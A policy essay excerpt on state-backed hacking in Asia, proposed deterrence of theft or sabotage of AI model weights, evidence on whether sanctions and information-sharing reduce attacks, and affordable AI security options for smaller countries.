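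South Korea has often blamed North Korea for attacks without doing much in response. It first imposed its own sanctions over North Korean hacking in 2023. Its agencies also tend to act separately. After hackers attacked defence companies in 2024, the intelligence service issued a warning, but police and the defence procurement agency didn't announce follow-up inspections until months later.

Under Bae's framework, the national cyber crisis centre would coordinate technical work, investigations, diplomacy and sanctions. The intelligence service would lead operations in peacetime and the military in war. The president or the national security office would approve operations with serious diplomatic or military consequences, and parliament would receive regular secret reports. These checks are meant to hold the agencies accountable and give them enough legal certainty to act.

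Most of the attackers' activity happens in third countries. Bae cites a Microsoft report that only 1% of the North Korean operations it observed in 2025 targeted South Korea, and contrasts this with 50% in 2023. The earlier figure includes attacks on the United States, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. South Korea has limited power over servers in other countries. Bae says South Korea should act with the host country's consent or jointly with allies, which would make operations slower but less likely to harm a neutral data centre.

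Bae notes that Britain and Australia openly acknowledge offensive cyber operations, while Japan passed a law in 2025 that allows some active defence under independent supervision. Singapore concentrates on preventing attacks at home and joining international police operations.

### Declared penalties for attacks on AI

Declaring a penalty in advance is meant to deter attackers by making them expect punishment. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the United States prepare a detailed, mostly secret plan for responding to theft or sabotage of AI, and publish a shorter statement. Belmark, for instance, might announce that it would impose sanctions on any state that stole a company's model weights, but keep its other options secret.

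According to the agenda, foreign governments may think they can attack privately owned AI companies with few consequences, because Washington has never explained how it would respond. But a very precise threat could force Washington to retaliate unwisely, and rivals may not believe a vague one. A public list of protected data centres would also show rivals which ones matter most. It is also hard to establish who is responsible for an attack, especially when proxies carry it out.

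Deterring all sabotage would also conflict with Hendrycks and colleagues' idea that rival powers should remain able to disrupt each other's most dangerous projects. A government would have to decide whether to prevent such attacks altogether or only stop them from escalating.

A threat to retaliate also deters less when carrying it out would harm trade. Just Security's *America’s Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* reports that in December 2025 the White House backed away from sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over a major hacking campaign, reportedly to preserve a trade truce. Smaller countries have even more to lose. The Philippines did not officially blame China, its largest trading partner, after hackers stole military data.

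Just Security and CNAS's *Cyber Crossroads in the Indo-Pacific* (2025) both propose a "Cyber Shield" in which the United States and its Asian treaty allies would help one another defend their networks and jointly respond to attacks. If several members accused China on the same day, China could still retaliate against one of them, but it would be harder to single out a small country. This would work only if the larger members accepted some of the economic cost.

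### Do sharing and deterrence reduce attacks?

There is little direct evidence that measures such as sanctions deter state-backed hackers. CNAS concluded in 2025 that American statements and targeted sanctions had "failed to stem rising threats" in the region. CSIS reports that expulsions and sanctions after Russia's interference in the 2016 American election did not fully stop it. North Korean hackers responded to financial restrictions by moving to informal brokers and services that disguise cryptocurrency payments, which suggests the restrictions hindered them but did not make them stop.

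Rising attacks do not prove that penalties are useless, because attacks might have risen even faster without them. Comparing countries would not easily show whether penalties work, because governments tend to announce them when attacks are already increasing, which could make them look ineffective or even harmful. Successful deterrence is also hard to see, since intelligence services do not disclose the operations they decided against.

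The evidence for sharing is more about how quickly attacks are resolved than how many occur. Britain's government says it detected and resolved 79% of phishing attacks within 24 hours in the year to August 2025. The fast response probably protected people who would otherwise have opened the fake pages, but it does not show that criminals created fewer of them. *AI Security Priorities* calls the existing sharing centres effective but does not measure how many attacks they prevented.

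An AI centre could collect better evidence from the start by recording how long each warning took and how many members then found or blocked the same attack. A deterrence policy has no measure as simple, which is a reason to expect less from it, even though the experts ranked it first.

### What smaller states can afford

Most countries cannot copy the larger powers. Australia plans to spend about $10 billion over ten years to expand its main cyber agency's capabilities, while the Philippines has only around 200 highly certified security professionals. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that even American AI companies would need at least five years and help from national security agencies to reach SL5. A small country that wants to host the most valuable model weights would need a lot of outside help.

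Woodward and Rogoyski suggest some cheaper options.

| Option | Rough cost | What it gives the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers to run models for essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A fallback if a foreign company withdraws its model |
| Adapting an open model to the national language | Under $10 million per model | A service that foreign companies may neglect |
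| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Its own judgement of what a model can safely do |
| Legal control of data and the power to audit systems | Modest | More say over what foreign suppliers can see |

Small countries can also share a reserve data centre. Suppose five countries each have a 10% chance of needing one in a given year. If they built one together, two or more of them would need it in about 8% of years, and not necessarily at the same time. Each would pay roughly a fifth of the cost. But five neighbours threatened by the same war might all need it in the same week, so it would be better to include some distant partners and agree beforehand who gets to use it first.

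American military teams have also helped more than 30 countries search their networks for intruders, but a host country has to be willing to let the teams in. Countries that fear retaliation can follow Singapore, which in 2025 publicly named a hacking group without naming China. Naming the group gives other potential victims something to look for and avoids an open accusation.

Bargaining over access costs much less than building computers. Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent countries to seek advance notice of any future restrictions, published rules for them and exemptions for allies. A small state has little influence alone unless it has something the producers need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. A group of customers might have more influence, because American AI companies earn a growing share of their income abroad. But in June 2026, Washington was willing to override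 that commercial interest overnight.
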